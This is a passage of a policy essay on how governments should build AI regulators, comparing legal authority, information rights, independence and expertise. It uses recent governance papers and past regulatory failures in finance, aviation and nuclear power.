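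The strongest evidence for putting legal authority first comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026). The paper covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which it counts as home to a frontier developer. Of the 136 provisions it identifies on evaluating or verifying AI, 90 allow or require self-assessment and only six are in binding law. Only two of those six, in the EU and South Korea, impose an evaluation duty on the model's developer. (The abstract leaves out South Korea.) Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the gap outside the EU is "in authority rather than in capability".

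This is good evidence that legal power is rare, but not that it works, because the study counts provisions rather than changes in what developers do. Governments can also have power over companies without legal force. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

Winter and Bullock call the power to gather information "one top priority", with audits as the next step. They emphasise how small the burden would be. Under the reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* goes further and proposes that regulators have extensive rights to information and watch each company all the time instead of waiting for periodic reports.

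The best evidence for this view is the Danish tax experiment, in which people hid almost none of the income that their employers and banks had already reported. But officials can understand a payslip, and they may not be able to understand a frontier AI system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* distinguishes a regulator that lacks information from one that couldn't make sense of the system even with full disclosure. More reports help the first kind of regulator much more than the second.

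States may also start with information because it is easier. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes how North Carolina's executive could create oversight teams and inventories of the AI systems its agencies use without new legislation, but needed the legislature to establish state enforcement or a right for citizens to sue. An existing office can also take on an inventory, whereas a complaints body with real authority needs new staff. The order in which governments build these capacities is therefore weak evidence of which ones matter most.

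In *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) calls for an expert agency that politicians can't pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. A separate policy, which opponents are challenging in court, would let the administration strip about 50,000 civil servants of their protection from dismissal. Mukunda fears that an official could then lose their job for reporting that a favoured company's model is unsafe. He adds that companies can plan around strict rules more easily than around rules that change with each president.

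The way CAISI was treated in 2026 supports the concern about political interference. But Britain's AISI gives reason to doubt that formal independence has to come first, since it is part of a government department and gets much of its influence from being close to ministers.

Other writers worry more about independence from the companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, map industry interference and what they regard as government complicity in it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) applies the concern to AISI, whose good relations with developers give it access but may reduce willingness to enforce more strictly. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of auditors chosen by developers, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. That would work best for harms small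 enough to insure.

Independence can conflict with the other dimensions. Ball notes that experts who join a private oversight body from AI companies may still have a financial stake in the industry. He suggests requiring staff to sell such holdings and limiting the share of employees with an industry background. Either rule would shrink an already small pool of recruits.

Nguyen and colleagues discuss the same problem in a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body. They compare its funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose income came from the companies whose debt they rated. Under the plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. But Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an independent body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what a company chooses to show it.

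### What failed in banking, aviation and nuclear power

Mukunda cites the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings about weak and captured regulators. Official investigators examined both in detail, and others did the same for failures at nuclear plants.

In its 2011 report, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had the power to protect the financial system but had often chosen not to use it. The Federal Reserve, for example, could have set stricter nationwide standards for mortgage lending years before it did. The commission found one important gap in the law, created in 2000 when Congress blocked most regulation of privately traded derivatives. The six Democratic appointees endorsed the report, but the four Republican appointees dissented and gave other explanations for the crisis.

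From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme that closely resembled today's AI testing agreements. The SEC's inspector general found that its staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns, including a heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the bank reduce the risk. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. That September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and blamed its failure on the banks' freedom to opt out. The SEC had useful information, but its authority was weak and it did not use that authority forcefully.

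The problem was different at Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that suffered a bank run in 2007. The Financial Services Authority, which supervised the bank, audited its own performance and found that too few people had been working on Northern Rock, that managers had not checked their work properly, and that supervisors had not made full use of the information they held. The authority had the legal power to intervene, but its administrative capacity failed.

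The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX. A House committee's Democratic majority reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the plane's two crashes. Key FAA staff didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. The majority also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected, and that the Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf had conflicting loyalties.

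The main failures were therefore in information and independence, although an international panel also urged the FAA to check whether its Boeing office had enough experienced specialists. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The FAA could already refuse a certificate, but fixing the failures in information and independence took new legislation.

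Nuclear inspection is a good test of how much regulators gain from being on site. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at American power plants. The commission had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Its own task force found that the commission had failed to put together information it already had. Rust and acid deposits had appeared around the plant for years, but nobody had recognised what they meant.

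Commission staff had also drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 because of possible cracks, but then let it run until February 2002. The commission's inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner financial harm had strongly influenced this decision, though the commission's chairman disputed the finding. Being on site gave the regulator information, but the regulator also needed people who could interpret that information and officials willing to order an expensive shutdown.

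Japanese investigators went furthest in blaming a regulator's lack of independence. In 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made. It found that the nuclear regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, lacked both independence and expertise. Japan replaced the regulator with a separate authority that year.

The American and Japanese investigations found that regulators lacked independence or the will to confront a company, but the Northern Rock investigation found hardly any sign of this. Money was rarely the main problem. Legal authority also looks less important than the other dimensions, but these industries are a poor test of it. Banks, aircraft and reactors all needed official permission to operate, so investigators could not observe what happens when a regulator has no power to withhold it. The closest case is the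 voluntary supervision of investment banks, which failed.

Because official inquiries follow disasters and aren't held into banks that stayed safe under supervisors with close ties to the industry, these cases also can't show how often such ties do harm. They do suggest that independence becomes the limiting factor once a regulator has money, staff and legal powers. A lack of independence may therefore become a bigger problem for AI regulators as they gain those resources.

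### Three starting points

A government can use this evidence to decide what to improve first, given what it already has.

| Starting point | Most urgent need | Next | Least useful on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth but no statute | Legal power, beginning with a right to information | Expert staff | A larger budget |
| A statute but few experts | Expert staff | Use of existing rights to information | More legal powers |
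| Experts but only voluntary access | A legal right to test models | Power to act on the results | More testers |

The US federal government is the clearest example of a state that has money but lacks a statute. President Trump's order of June 2026 invites developers to share models with federal testers, but Koonin notes in a Hoover Institution paper that the order expressly rules out being read as permission for compulsory licensing. The president had already withdrawn a more ambitious draft. Congress could double CAISI's budget without giving the centre a right to see any model. A short reporting law of the kind Winter and Bullock want would improve the weakest dimension at little cost, but Congress would have to be willing to pass it and a president would have to let officials use it.

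Recruitment should start at the same time, because the government can't hire a skilled team on the day a law takes effect. Until Congress acts, agencies can also use powers they already have over other companies. Schwab and colleagues found that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the financial firms it supervises to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. An American bank supervisor could ask for similar reviews, but they would reach OpenAI only through its customers and would reveal little about models it hadn't released.

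Money could become a constraint again if good oversight requires much more computing. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warns of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to advanced chips can do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*). The US government could easily afford the computing to test models or search through agents' records, so the expense would mainly limit small countries and universities.

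The EU and several American states have AI statutes but few experts. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states are implementing AI laws without the expertise that federal agencies and large companies have. More powers would do little for a regulator that can't judge the answers to questions it already has the right to ask. The main exception is models still in testing, because lawyers dispute whether the EU's powers cover them.

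Expertise also helps make the law usable. Safety tests are the most common kind of test in the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, but most of these provisions don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure. Somebody with technical knowledge has to settle these points before a regulator can say a company has broken the rule. The European Commission has promised to fund more evaluation capacity by 2027.

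Britain, Japan and Canada are closer to having experts with only voluntary access. Their governments test models themselves, but developers take part by agreement. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. Britain has done better, but companies could still withdraw its access.

Suppose a testing body has access to five of six developers and finds 80% of the dangerous flaws in their models. If half of all such flaws are in the sixth developer's models, the body finds only 40% of the total. Finding every flaw in the first five developers' models would raise that to 50%, whereas a legal right to test the sixth developer's models would raise it to 80% with the same staff. The one-half figure is invented, but a developer with something to hide does have more reason to refuse testing.

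A legal right could damage the cooperation AISI now gets from developers. A developer that voluntarily shares early versions and engineers' time might give only what the law requires once testing is compulsory. In this example, the law would still be worth having unless it cut the share of flaws that testers found in each company's models from 80% to below 40%.
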